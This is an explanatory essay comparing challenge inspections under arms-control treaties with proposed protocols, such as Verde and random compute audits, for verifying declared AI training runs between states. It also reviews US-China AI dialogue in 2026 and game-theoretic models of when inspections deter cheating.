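# Challenge inspections in arms control and what they suggest about disputes over AI training runs

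## How a treaty challenge and a dispute over a computation work

A state can demand a challenge inspection of another state that it suspects of violating an agreement between them. Several arms control agreements include this right. The best-known example is in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997 and bans making, keeping and using chemical weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, has a related power to request a special inspection. States and the agency have seldom used these rights. No state appears ever to have demanded a challenge inspection under the Convention, although members have publicly accused one another of breaking it.

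The record of challenge inspections is relevant to artificial intelligence (AI) because some proposals for verifying AI agreements also depend on one party challenging another. A state would report how it had trained a model, and the report would stand unless another party disputed it. Computer scientists have worked out in some detail how to settle such a dispute once it begins. Governments have decades of experience with other weapons that bears on whether any party would begin one.

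### Who starts an inspection, and what starting one implies

Most inspections under arms control agreements are routine. An international body visits sites that a state has declared and checks them against the state's own reports. The IAEA does this at nuclear plants, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which administers the Chemical Weapons Convention, does it at chemical plants. The body plans these visits itself, and they involve no accusation against the state.

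A treaty with quota inspections lets each rival inspect the other at short notice a fixed number of times a year without giving a reason. New START, the treaty on strategic nuclear arms between the United States and Russia that expired in February 2026, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. An American team might have chosen a particular Russian missile base because it suspected something, perhaps from satellite pictures, or because it was working through a list. It did not have to say which, so the Russian government had no accusation to answer.

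A government that requests a challenge inspection must say what it suspects. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the request must identify the provision at issue and the circumstances behind the concern. The request is therefore a written accusation by one government against another, made before an international body.

The special inspection is harder to classify. The IAEA initiates it, and no state has to accuse anyone. The agency's standard safeguards agreement allows one when the agency considers the information from a state, including the state's explanations and the results of routine inspections, inadequate for the agency to do its job. The agreement also allows one to check a special report the state has filed, for instance about a loss of material. Formally, a request can mean no more than that the agency lacks information, but a government whose explanations the agency has just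 found inadequate will probably take it as something closer to an accusation.

### How the Verde protocol settles a dispute

A large AI model is a set of numbers, often billions of them, which training adjusts in many small steps. In each step, the computer runs a batch of data through the model, measures the error, works out how much each number contributed to it, and changes the numbers accordingly. Because all of this is arithmetic, two computers that start from the same values and correctly run the same program on the same data should finish with the same numbers. If the results differ, at least one computer did not follow the program, either by accident or because someone deliberately changed the computation.

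In dispute-based verification, a claim about a computation stands unless a challenger contests it. If one does, a procedure finds who is wrong. The procedure usually comes from refereed delegation, a protocol in which two parties who disagree about a computation find the first step where they differ, and a referee checks that step. If both parties began in the same state and ended in different ones, there must be a step where they agreed on the state before it and disagreed on the state after it, and at least one of them got that step wrong. The referee can have far less computing power than the parties because it checks only that step instead of repeating the whole computation.

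*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts refereed delegation to machine learning. It addresses a commercial problem in which a client pays several outside providers to train the same model and trusts none of them. Producing a mathematical proof that the work was correct takes at least ten thousand times as much computation as the work itself. Under Verde, the providers only have to keep records good enough to settle a dispute.

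The records are checkpoints, which each provider, or trainer, saves at intervals during training. Each checkpoint contains the model's weights and the running values that the training algorithm keeps. The trainer runs the checkpoint through a hash function to produce a commitment, a short cryptographic fingerprint that ties the trainer to that record without revealing it. Nobody can feasibly construct a second record with the same fingerprint, so a trainer that has handed over a fingerprint cannot later substitute a different checkpoint.

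Suppose that two trainers have each run 8,000 steps, saved a checkpoint every 400 steps, and reported different final models. Both send the referee their 20 fingerprints. The lists agree up to step 3,200 and differ at step 3,600, so the first disagreement is somewhere between those steps. Each trainer reruns those 400 steps from its checkpoint at step 3,200, taking a fingerprint every 20 steps. The new lists first differ between steps 3,440 and 3,460. The trainers rerun those 20 steps with a fingerprint at every step, and the referee sees that they first disagree at step 3,447. Each trainer has rerun 420 steps, a little over 5% of the original work, and has sent the referee only lists of fingerprints.

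The referee could now run step 3,447 itself, but for a large model even one step needs more memory and computing power than a referee with modest hardware has, so Verde narrows the dispute again, to a single operation within the step. A training step consists of many operations, most of them multiplications of large tables of numbers, joined in a fixed order so that the output of one becomes the input of another. For each operation, each trainer records what the operation was, where its inputs came from, and the fingerprints of its inputs and outputs. Both trainers send the referee a fingerprint of each record, and the referee looks for the first operation where these fingerprints differ.

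A dishonest trainer might give the referee one account while it searches for the step and a different one while it searches for the operation. Arun and colleagues prevent this by defining a checkpoint's fingerprint as a combined fingerprint of all the operation records in the step that led to it. The referee combines the list it has just received and checks whether the result matches the fingerprint the trainer committed to earlier.

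Both trainers then open their records of the disputed operation. If the records name different operations or different connections, the referee compares them with the program that the client specified. If the trainers disagree about an input, the referee asks each to show that it came from the agreed checkpoint or from an undisputed earlier operation. The referee calculates something only if both trainers accept the inputs and the operation but report different outputs. It then performs that one operation on the inputs to see whose answer is right. According to Arun and colleagues, this takes about a hundredth of the computing needed to run the model.

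### What the procedure guarantees, and on what conditions

If at least one trainer is honest, the referee will accept the honest result, no matter how many others there are, and will have proof against every trainer that reported something else. A majority vote would be weaker because it fails if most trainers cheat.

If all the trainers are dishonest, the referee will still catch all but one, and will accept that one's wrong result. If they all report the same wrong result, no dispute arises and the referee checks nothing. Arun and colleagues therefore want a wide pool of trainers that are unlikely to collude, and some payment for taking part in disputes. They leave the design of that payment to others.

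It is odd to assume that either of two rival states is "honest", but *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) offers some reason to think that the assumption can be relaxed. Its protocols address a related problem, in which a weak verifier must decide which of two finished models performs better, with help from two powerful parties, one of which may be lying. When the two report different values, the verifier checks one of the disputed values itself and from then on relies on the party that got it right. The paper cautiously suggests that guarantees of this kind often seem to hold when both parties are self-interested, as long as their goals are opposed, and it cites working systems that pay parties to tell the truth. But two governments that both had something to hide might prefer not to challenge each other's declarations, in which case their goals would not be opposed in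 the way the argument requires.

Both trainers must also have the complete program, the starting values and the training data, and the referee must have access to them. This is easy to arrange when a client has written the job and hired everyone involved. A state that declared a training run would have to give a challenger, or someone the challenger trusted, the same material, which includes much of what makes the model valuable. The challenger would also need a second result to compare with the declared one, so somebody would have to train the model again.

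Honest runs must also match bit for bit, and on ordinary hardware they often do not. Computers round each sum, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, if a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 0.4 to 100, and then adds another 0.4, it rounds back to 100 both times. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. Different chips split up their work differently, so they add in different orders. Over a long training run the discrepancies accumulate, and two honest trainers end up with different fingerprints.

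Arun and colleagues address this with RepOps, a library of standard operations rewritten so that every chip adds in the same order. RepOps slows training by an amount that depends considerably on the chip and the model. More importantly for large declared runs, it guarantees matching results only when each party uses a single graphics processor (GPU), and it supports only 32-bit arithmetic. Developers train the largest models on many thousands of processors at once. Arun and colleagues think the same principle would extend to several processors but leave this to future work, so no one has yet shown the bit-for-bit match that a dispute between states would depend on at anything near the relevant scale.

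*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) had addressed the same difficulty a year earlier. The scheme is "optimistic" in that the client accepts the trainer's result unless a third-party auditor, who can repeat the training, contests it. To make the two runs match, the trainer calculates at a higher precision than it needs, rounds the results back, and logs the cases where a tiny difference might have changed the direction of rounding. The auditor then follows the log. In tests, this gave exact replication across three types of Nvidia processor, for models of up to 117 million parameters. Arun and colleagues object that the logs are bulky and that the method assumes, without any guarantee, that discrepancies always stay small enough for the extra precision to absorb. Using one trainer and one auditor is nevertheless closer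 to what a treaty would need than using several hired providers, because a single party carries out a declared training run.

### The two procedures side by side

The comparison below uses the Chemical Weapons Convention as the treaty example because its challenge procedure is the most fully specified. National technical means are a state's own satellites, sensors and other intelligence used to check compliance. Managed access is a set of rules that let the inspected state protect secrets while inspectors check whether it is complying.

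| | Challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention | Dispute over a computation under Verde |
|---|---|---|
| Who accuses | Any member state, against any other | No one by name; two results that differ set the procedure off |
| On what evidence | The accuser's own information, which may come from national technical means | Fingerprints that do not match |
| Who must open what | The inspected state opens the site, under managed access | Both parties send fingerprints and then open the record of one operation; the referee has access to the program and data from the start |
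| Who decides | Inspectors report what they found; a council of member states considers whether there was a violation | The referee, by comparing records and, if need be, recalculating one operation |
| How long it takes | At most 108 hours from the team's arrival in the country to access, then up to 84 hours of inspection unless the inspected state agrees to more; the council's review follows | No fixed limit; a few exchanges of fingerprints, with short stretches of re-training in between |

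The two procedures differ most in the rows on evidence and decision. A government that requests a challenge inspection risks its reputation on intelligence that may be wrong and that it may not want to reveal. Inspectors may then find an empty building, which proves little either way, and the governments on the council may vote with their allies. Under Verde, the challenger has no sources to protect, and the referee's finding leaves almost no room for politics. The finding could still have an innocent explanation if the hardware failed to reproduce the run exactly.

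Both procedures depend on the accused party's cooperation. A client can stop paying a provider that refuses to answer the referee, but if a state refuses access to a building or a training record, only other states can make it comply.

### False declarations and undeclared runs

A declared training run is one that a state has reported, with claims about its size, data or method. A state could break an agreement on training runs by making a false declaration about a run or by carrying out an undeclared one.

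A dispute over a computation tests a declared run. If a developer declares that it kept certain biological data out of training but in fact used them, anyone who repeats the run from the declared data will get a different model, and the dispute will lead back to the first step at which the hidden data made a difference. This assumes that the developer committed to the model it actually uses, not a harmless substitute. If a run is undeclared, a challenger has no fingerprints to compare and no program to repeat. A perfect result on the declared run also doesn't show what else the developer did. The developer could truthfully report 8,000 steps, pass every check, and then continue training from the final checkpoint in an undeclared building.

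Negotiators designed challenge inspections largely to reach undeclared sites. Routine inspectors visit the sites a state has declared, and a state that wants to cheat will leave its forbidden work off the list. A challenge under the Chemical Weapons Convention can name any location on another member's territory or under its control, declared or not. Even this may not reach far enough for AI, because a developer can rent computers abroad. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions that cover advanced chips in overseas data centres where Chinese entities can rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A challenger that suspected a training run in one of these data centres would have to direct its demand to a third country.

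A treaty challenge and a dispute over a computation are therefore less alike than they first appear. The refereed protocols are like a very exact routine inspection, except that somebody has to request it. A random audit, which examines records chosen by chance and implies no suspicion, could check some of the same things about a declared run without a request. To find an undeclared run, a state would first need a lead from outside the protocol, such as intelligence about a data centre's power use or an insider's report, and would then need a right to act on it.

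### Where matters stand in December 2026

Neither kind of violation can yet occur between rival powers, because no known agreement between them requires them to declare training runs. The United States and China, the two leading developers, held their first dialogue on AI only in September 2026, during a round of trade consultations, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng and US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent led the dialogue.

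Later that month President Trump received President Xi in Washington. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, and China's State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both texts, which are much the same apart from the name. The governments would exchange views on risks and benefits, meet again in or by November, and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Neither quoted passage mentions reporting or inspecting training. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit closed without a formal AI agreement.

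The autumn added one substantive understanding, on the use of AI in war. Trump and Xi met again around the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November and, on Bessent's account, agreed that a human must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks includes this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes. Before the trip, Bessent had also said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would not commit either side to showing the other a particular model.

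The two governments set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by the Taiwanese news outlet UDN. In early December it was still unclear whether the round had taken place and what had resulted. The presidents were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

American companies have accepted somewhat firmer obligations at home. Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul* reports that those that signed a voluntary White House accord in September have agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. The accord is between the companies and their own government, and gives China no right to see anything.

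Specialists expect the dialogue to produce little more than a working incident channel in the near term. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, judged that September's limited results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought that even for the channel, each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other.

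## Three readings of a right that is rarely used

When negotiators finished the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1992, some people expected members to request at least three or four challenge inspections annually in its early years. Robert Mathews, an Australian defence scientist who worked on the negotiations, recalls this in a chapter of Thakur and Haru's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006). At that rate, members would have made fifteen to twenty requests by 2002, but they had made none.

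Diplomats and researchers disagree about what the rare use of challenge inspections means. Some conclude that states will not accuse one another, so an agreement that depends on accusations will fail. Others think that the right deters cheating and encourages private settlements simply by being available. More recently, some AI verification researchers have looked to other precedents, because inspectors could check computing records at random without anyone first suspecting a violation.

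### States will not accuse one another

*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, June 2026) considers what kind of inspectorate an AI treaty would need if states agreed to one. It uses a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties, compiled by the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University. In treaties between two states, the parties nearly always inspect each other. Treaties with many members use international inspectors about ten times as often as two-party treaties do. The paper suggests this is partly because governments find it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as political.

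International inspectors still depend on someone to request a challenge inspection. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, states have not invoked these inspections when a great power backs the violator. They conclude that "verification cannot depend on a state being willing to accuse", and propose that anomalies in computing data trigger a challenge automatically.

They do not explain why a patron makes such a difference, but it is probably because a government that accuses a great power's client also antagonizes the great power. Even if inspectors find proof, the patron can defend its client in whatever council decides on the consequences. The accuser may therefore damage its relations with the patron for a finding that changes nothing. Uzumcu (2024), a former head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), recalled that a challenge inspection would have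 been the normal response to reported chemical attacks in Syria, an ally of Russia, but that no member was willing to request one and he had no authority to start one himself.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues make the point about patrons in a single clause without listing the cases behind it, and their research on challenge inspections was still under way when they wrote. If they are right, the problem could be worse for AI, because in an agreement between the United States and China, the state under suspicion would itself be a great power and would need no patron.

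An older argument is that the right weakens if nobody uses it. In May 2002, 28 experts from eight countries met in Washington to work through an imaginary challenge inspection. Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, reported that some officials and analysts worried the right would lose all political credibility and stop deterring violations unless members used it soon. By then the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of breaking the Convention, and Cuba had accused the United States of breaking it at the American base at Guantánamo Bay, but neither accuser had requested a challenge inspection.

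Accusations of this kind may do more harm than silence, because they show a cheating government that its accusers won't request the inspection that could expose it. Delay also makes the first request harder. Tucker expected the first challenge inspection to attract intense political attention and influence how all later ones were conducted, and warned that a badly run one could undermine the credibility of the whole Convention. A government would want to be very sure of its case before requesting one. Nineteen years after the workshop, the Arms Control Association (2021), a research and advocacy group in Washington, was still urging members to set a precedent.

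People who worry about disuse propose different remedies. The British government argued that members should request challenge inspections reasonably often, because the right would deter would-be violators more if they had seen it used. Andersson Sundén and colleagues doubt that governments can be relied on to make the requests at all, so they want a different way to start an inspection.

### The right works in reserve

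American officials have described the right to challenge as a deterrent while declining to use it. In January 2002 John Bolton, then under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that challenge inspections both deter would-be violators and establish facts. When Arms Control Today, a specialist magazine, asked the US official Donald Mahley why the United States had never requested one, he called the right "a very important deterrent element" of the Convention.

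In another chapter of Thakur and Haru's book, Masahiko Asada, a Japanese professor of international law, explains how the deterrent should work. Because a challenge can reach undeclared sites at short notice, a government that wants to make nerve agent in secret cannot count on avoiding inspection by leaving the site off its declaration. It would have roughly five days to prepare, but Asada cites experts who think modern equipment could find traces of a chemical agent in a reaction vessel even after extensive cleaning. A government that expects exposure, and perhaps sanctions, may decide not to make the agent.

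If the right to request an inspection deters governments that would otherwise have cheated, their rivals find nothing to complain about. Successful deterrence would therefore lead to few or no requests.

The right could also make governments more willing to settle doubts in private. The Convention urges members, but doesn't oblige them, to try to resolve concerns among themselves before requesting an inspection. According to Mathews, the United States told a review conference in 2003 that it had used the consultation provisions many times, "often with great success", and Britain said that it had used them too. A government asked an awkward question in private has a reason to answer it, since the questioner could otherwise make the matter public and demand access.

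This order of events is U.S. policy. In its compliance report, the U.S. State Department (2019) said that governments should in most cases first use diplomacy to resolve concerns that arise from declarations or inspection results. It described a challenge inspection as an "escalatory step" that remained available if diplomacy failed. The U.S. State Department (2024) repeated the policy.

The experts at the 2002 workshop gave practical reasons for starting with private talks. Many countries would regard a challenge without prior talks as a "slap in the face", according to Tucker. But talks would warn a violator and might give it time to remove evidence. The experts therefore preferred talks for minor concerns and a challenge for serious ones, such as evidence that a state was producing chemical weapons. If governments followed this advice, they would request challenge inspections only when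 they had good evidence of a serious violation, and such cases might be rare.

It is hard to know how much the consultations have achieved, because governments hold them in confidence and the report of great success comes from a government that took part. Confidentiality is also part of their appeal, because it lets a government correct an incomplete declaration without publicly admitting that it broke the treaty.

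Not everyone who wants challenge inspections to be rare believes that they deter violations. India objected to the British proposal for regular use by comparing an inspection to entering someone else's house, which nobody should treat as casual or routine. China and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mainly developing countries, wanted challenge inspections only as a last resort. India said it worried that members would abuse the right, a concern that would be just as reasonable if the right deterred nobody. Asada accepts the case for deterrence but considers the failure to use the right perhaps the system's biggest problem. He argues that, to be deterred, a would-be violator must believe that an inspection could really take place and find something.

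The OPCW's staff continue to prepare for a challenge inspection request. In 2003 members asked them to maintain a high standard of readiness and to keep the organisation's council informed. The Director-General was still reporting to the council in July 2025, in the *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025).

### Computing records may need a different precedent

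A challenge inspection begins with one government's suspicion of another. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* uses the word "challenge" for a routine random audit, which requires no such suspicion. The 2026 working paper, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, describes a system in which a state would commit to records of what its AI chips had computed. The other side would later select some of those records at random for checking in a secure environment. Cankaya wants to automate the process as far as possible and expects it to screen millions of computations a day.

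The argument rests on how often the checks happen. Cankaya takes from cryptography the idea of a covert adversary, a party that will cheat only if it expects to stay hidden. Such a party is deterred when

*p* × *C* > *G*,

where *p* is the chance of detection, *C* is the cost of getting caught and *G* is the expected gain from cheating. Random checks can make *p* large without anyone knowing where to look. Suppose that one record in every 1,000 contains a violation, and that a check of such a record always exposes it. The chance that 3,000 random checks all miss is 0.999 multiplied by itself 3,000 times, or about 5%, so the cheater has a 95% chance of getting caught. With violations in only one record in 100,000, the same number of checks would catch the cheater just 3% of the time, but a large training run would be hard to fit into so few records.

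The calculation covers only computing that leaves a record, so it does not help with undeclared runs. Where there are records, a random audit is closer to a quota inspection than to a challenge inspection, because the verifier does not have to give a reason. It goes further than a quota inspection because nobody chooses the target.

Cankaya points out that a record may fail a check because the state cheated, a chip made an error, or the checking software misjudged an unusual case, and the failure alone does not show which. Cheaters have less to fear if they can plausibly blame a malfunction, but the agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every malfunction as cheating. Cankaya therefore wants the parties to agree in advance on stages of further disclosure and investigation that end in a clear finding of either error or malice. One government might still have to accuse another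 afterwards, but it would have evidence from a procedure that both had accepted.

The idea of modelling AI verification on regular inspections is a little older. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) compared training AI models on thousands of specialised chips with activities covered by three types of nuclear agreement. Under non-proliferation treaties, states report their nuclear material and international inspectors regularly check the reports. Under the more demanding treaties between Washington and Moscow, each side reported its weapons and the other checked by satellite and on site. For nuclear test bans, a worldwide network of sensors monitors for explosions.

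Baker found that the strongest widely used system of each type had no known major failures, and that these systems had detected the few serious violations states were known to have attempted. This record excludes any cheating that nobody discovered. Baker also describes weaker systems that failed. The IAEA's earlier inspections concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons despite the inspections.

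After the discovery of Iraq's programme, governments strengthened the IAEA's powers through Additional Protocols, which states accept on top of their standard safeguards agreements. Baker notes that the political bar to inspecting a suspect site is much lower under these protocols, and that the IAEA does so much more often. Under the procedure, which Asada describes and which is known as complementary access, inspectors can visit to resolve a question or inconsistency in a state's information. The visit need not be based on a specific concern that the state has broken its agreement. This suggests that inspectors can sometimes look into a suspicion without formally accusing the state.

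This history made Baker cautiously optimistic about AI verification. He expected the main obstacles to be secrecy, cost and the lack of precedents and legal powers, but he thought preparation could reduce each to a level that states had managed in the nuclear case. Researchers would need to develop affordable ways to check chips without exposing the work done on them. Governments would need to set up a limited system early, with powers they could expand later. The strongest nuclear systems all grew out of weaker ones, and Washington and Moscow accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of long-range ones. Baker warned that states would probably not accept verification as costly for AI as for nuclear weapons, because in 2023 they gave AI's security risks a relatively low priority.

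Arms control negotiators have also tried to separate inspection from accusation. In 1989, during the talks on the Chemical Weapons Convention, Britain proposed letting any member request an inspection anywhere in another member's territory without alleging a violation. According to Asada, developing countries rejected the idea because it looked too much like a challenge inspection and because they did not want more inspectors at their industrial sites. In 2000, South Africa called for something similar, a purely technical procedure between routine inspections and politically charged challenge inspections. The 1989 objection suggests that some governments dislike the presence of inspectors as much as the accusation.

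In Europe, states stopped requiring an accusation after they had become used to inspecting one another. A 1986 agreement in Stockholm let a state request an inspection of another's military activities if it doubted the other's compliance and gave its reasons. Its 1994 successor dropped both conditions, and Asada thinks this was probably because requests had become routine. He suggests that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention could start a similar habit if one of them requested a challenge inspection of a friendly country over a technical question.

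### Where the readings part

It is difficult to judge from the number of requests whether an unused right deters cheating, because there would be no requests either if the right deterred everyone or if everyone was afraid to use it. It would help to know whether governments cheated while their rivals could request an inspection, and whether they had any reason to expect that their rivals would.

It would also help to know why suspicious governments did not request inspections. The right may have worked as intended if private talks settled their concerns, but its existence was not enough if they feared a retaliatory request or did not want to reveal their intelligence. A random audit could ease both fears, since it requires no intelligence to justify it and both sides would undergo it anyway. It would help less with another worry Asada raises, that inspectors might find nothing and so appear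 to clear a guilty state.

Comparing treaties may show whether governments behave differently when they can inspect without accusing anyone. If governments that avoid requesting challenge inspections readily carry out quota inspections, having to make an accusation may deter them. But governments that agree to quota inspections may already have been more willing to open their sites, and that may explain some of the difference.

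Much also depends on what follows a refusal. Refusing to open a record the other side picked at random might look worse than keeping inspectors out of a building, because the state would be breaking a routine it had accepted many times before. But if other governments do nothing, the state has still kept its secret.

Cost could discourage disputes even if nobody had to make an accusation. If repeating part of a training run and protecting its code and data make each dispute expensive, governments may raise disputes only over their most serious suspicions, much as they now do with challenge inspections.

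The last disagreement is over who can block a check. The Chemical Weapons Convention uses a stopping vote, under which a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council's members vote against it. A patron would need many allies to protect its client from inspection. It could protect its client more easily under an approving vote, which requires the council's consent for an inspection. But if Andersson Sundén and colleagues are right that patrons discourage governments from requesting inspections, the voting rule hardly matters. A random audit requires neither a request nor a vote, but the state that owns the data centre could still disconnect the equipment that makes the records.

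## Whether an unused right to challenge deters cheating

A government considering cheating wants to know how its rivals would react. The number of inspections they have requested is only a rough guide, because they may never have had a good reason to request one. Game theorists have studied such decisions since the early 1960s. Their models cannot show whether the right to challenge has deterred any particular government, but they do show the conditions under which it would deter one.

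### The inspection game

In an inspection game, an inspector with limited resources checks whether another player, the inspectee, is obeying a rule it would like to break. Dresher (1962) proposed the original version for the RAND Corporation in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*. The inspector could examine a fixed number of items or events, such as products of a weapons assembly line or tremors that might be nuclear tests, and had to choose which ones to examine.

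In the simplest version, each player makes one choice without knowing the other's. If the inspector were certain to inspect, the inspectee would comply, so the inspector would do better not to pay for an inspection that would find nothing. If the inspector were certain not to inspect, the inspectee would cheat, so the inspector would do better to inspect. Whatever fixed choices the players make, one of them has a reason to change.

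As long as inspections are reasonably cheap and effective, the game therefore has only a mixed equilibrium. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only their own, and in a mixed one the players choose at random. The inspector inspects just often enough that the inspectee does equally well by cheating or complying, and the inspectee cheats just often enough that the inspector does equally well by inspecting or not. So some cheating will occur, and some inspections will be wasted on an inspectee that is complying.

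Dresher's game has several rounds, so the inspector must also decide when to inspect. Von Stengel (2014) solves a general form of it in *Recursive Inspection Games*. In a small case, the inspector has one inspection to use over two months. An undetected violation gives the inspectee a payoff of 1 and the inspector a payoff of -1, and detection reverses these payoffs. In equilibrium, the inspector inspects in the first month with a probability of one third. If the inspectee cheats that month, it has a one-third chance of losing 1 and a two-thirds chance of gaining 1, for an average gain of one third. If it waits, there is a one-third chance that the inspector will use its inspection in the first month, and the inspectee can then cheat undetected in the second and gain 1. Otherwise, the inspectee complies in the second month and gains nothing, so waiting also gains it one third on average.

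An inspection held in reserve therefore deters perfectly in the last month, which seems to support saving it. Ferguson and Melolidakis's *On the Inspection Game* gives an example that points the other way. A firm has a truckload of toxic waste to dispose of each day for 20 days. Legal disposal costs half a unit. Dumping the waste in the river costs one unit if an inspector is watching and nothing otherwise. The inspector can watch the river on only one day, after which the firm can dump freely. Even so, the inspector's best strategy is to watch on the first day with a probability of one half. With any smaller chance of an inspection, dumping would be cheaper on average than legal disposal, and the firm would dump from the start. The inspection in reserve deters the firm only if the firm thinks the inspector may well use it that day.

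A treaty right to challenge can be usable more than once, so there is even less reason to save it. But the number of inspections available matters under some treaty designs. *Optimal cheating and inspection strategies under a chemical weapons treaty* (1990) modelled a ban that allowed a limited number of short-notice inspections at a production site. The inspector had to consider how much longer the treaty would last.

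In the 1960s Michael Maschler, another game theorist, examined what happens if the inspector can commit itself to a strategy and announce it. For instance, it might announce that it will inspect with a probability of 35%, without saying when. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995), in *Inspection Games*, call this leadership and argue that it applies naturally to inspections. The inspectee can no longer hope that the inspector will relax, so if the announced probability is high enough, the inspectee complies as long as the inspector has inspections left. Kilgour and Brams (1992), in *Putting the Other Side “On Notice” Can Induce Compliance in Arms Control*, studied inspections that can miss violations. They found that no equilibrium involves certain compliance when both sides choose at the same time, but that an inspector that announces its strategy first can deter cheating with certainty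 if inspections are good enough at detecting violations. Both sides generally do better when the inspector announces first.

But the announcement has to be credible. *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner* (Weissenberger, 1991) points out that an inspector whose announcement has worked will be tempted to stop checking, because it now expects the other side to comply. Routine inspections and quotas help because they give the inspector a schedule or a habit to keep to. A government with a right to challenge has to decide each time whether to use it, and may prefer not to.

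### When a challenge is worth making

Dresher's inspector must decide where to look without any clues, but a government considering a challenge usually has some evidence. Whether it should issue the challenge depends on how strong that evidence is and what the government stands to gain or lose.

Suppose that a government thinks there is a probability *p* that its rival is cheating. (In Cankaya's formula in the previous section, *p* was the chance of detection.) Exposing a real violation would bring the government a benefit *b*. Making the challenge costs *c* in any case, for example in money and diplomatic effort. If the inspectors find nothing, the government also pays a penalty *f*, which might include embarrassment, a retaliatory challenge and the loss of an intelligence source. To begin with, assume that inspectors always find a violation if there is one. On average, a challenge is then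 worth

*p* × *b* − *c* − (1 − *p*) × *f*.

This is greater than zero only if

*p* > (*c* + *f*) / (*b* + *f*).

If *b* is 10, *c* is 1 and *f* is 3, the government should challenge only if *p* is above 4/13, or about 31%. These numbers are purely illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. What they do show is how much depends on the penalty for finding nothing:

| Penalty for finding nothing (*f*) | Suspicion needed for a challenge, with *b* = 10 and *c* = 1 |
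|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 18% |
| 3 | 31% |
| 10 | 55% |
| 30 | 78% |

If a challenge carried no penalty, it would be worth making when the government saw a one-in-ten chance that its rival was cheating. With a penalty of 30, the government would not make a challenge even if it thought its rival was probably cheating.

If the rival has a powerful patron that will block any consequences, the benefit of exposing the violation might be only 2 instead of 10. With *c* at 1 and *f* at 3, the threshold then rises from 31% to 80%.

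Inspectors can also miss real violations. If they would find one only half the time, the threshold in the original example doubles to 62%. If they would find one less than about 31% of the time, a challenge is not worth making even when the government is certain that its rival is cheating. Such a government might publicly accuse its rival and still have good reason not to request an inspection.

The threshold also affects how much cheating occurs. In the mixed equilibrium, as von Stengel shows, each player's strategy depends on the other's payoffs. In this example, the inspectee cheats with a probability of 31% because that is the level at which the challenger is indifferent between challenging and staying silent. If the penalty for an unsuccessful challenge rises to 10, the probability of cheating rises to 55%. A harsher punishment for cheating reduces how often the challenger needs to challenge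 but doesn't change the rate of cheating. This result holds only if the challenger cannot commit in advance and has no evidence about the particular case, so it exaggerates the problem for most treaties. It still suggests that making unsuccessful challenges less embarrassing could reduce cheating more than tougher sanctions would.

### When cheating is worth the risk

A would-be cheater has a similar calculation to make. Let *q* be the chance that someone will challenge it if it cheats, *d* the chance that the inspectors will then catch it, *L* everything it would lose if they did, including the gains from cheating, and *G* the gain if nobody finds out. The right to challenge deters it if

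*q* × *d* × *L* > *G*.

Suppose the gain is 10, the loss is 100, and inspectors would catch the cheater half the time. The chance of a challenge then has to be above 20% to deter cheating. If the cheater thinks the chance is only 5%, the loss has to be above 400. Better inspection equipment raises *d*, but adds little deterrence if *q* is close to zero.

A violator may also lose less from being caught than the treaty's drafters hoped. In another RAND study, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Ikle (1960) argued that the risk of detection might not deter a violator unless it feared consequences that outweighed its gains. The consequences he considered were world opinion, the injured country's political reaction, military steps to restore the position that would have existed without an agreement, and measures that went further. Most of these depend on what other governments do after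 the inspectors report.

Lippitz and Strait (1989) added the risk of false accusations in *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections*. They worked at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, while the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating over short-notice inspections of suspect sites. In their model, the inspectee ranks four outcomes from best to worst: cheating undetected, complying without being challenged, cheating and being challenged, and complying but facing a groundless challenge. It complies only if complying has a higher average value than cheating.

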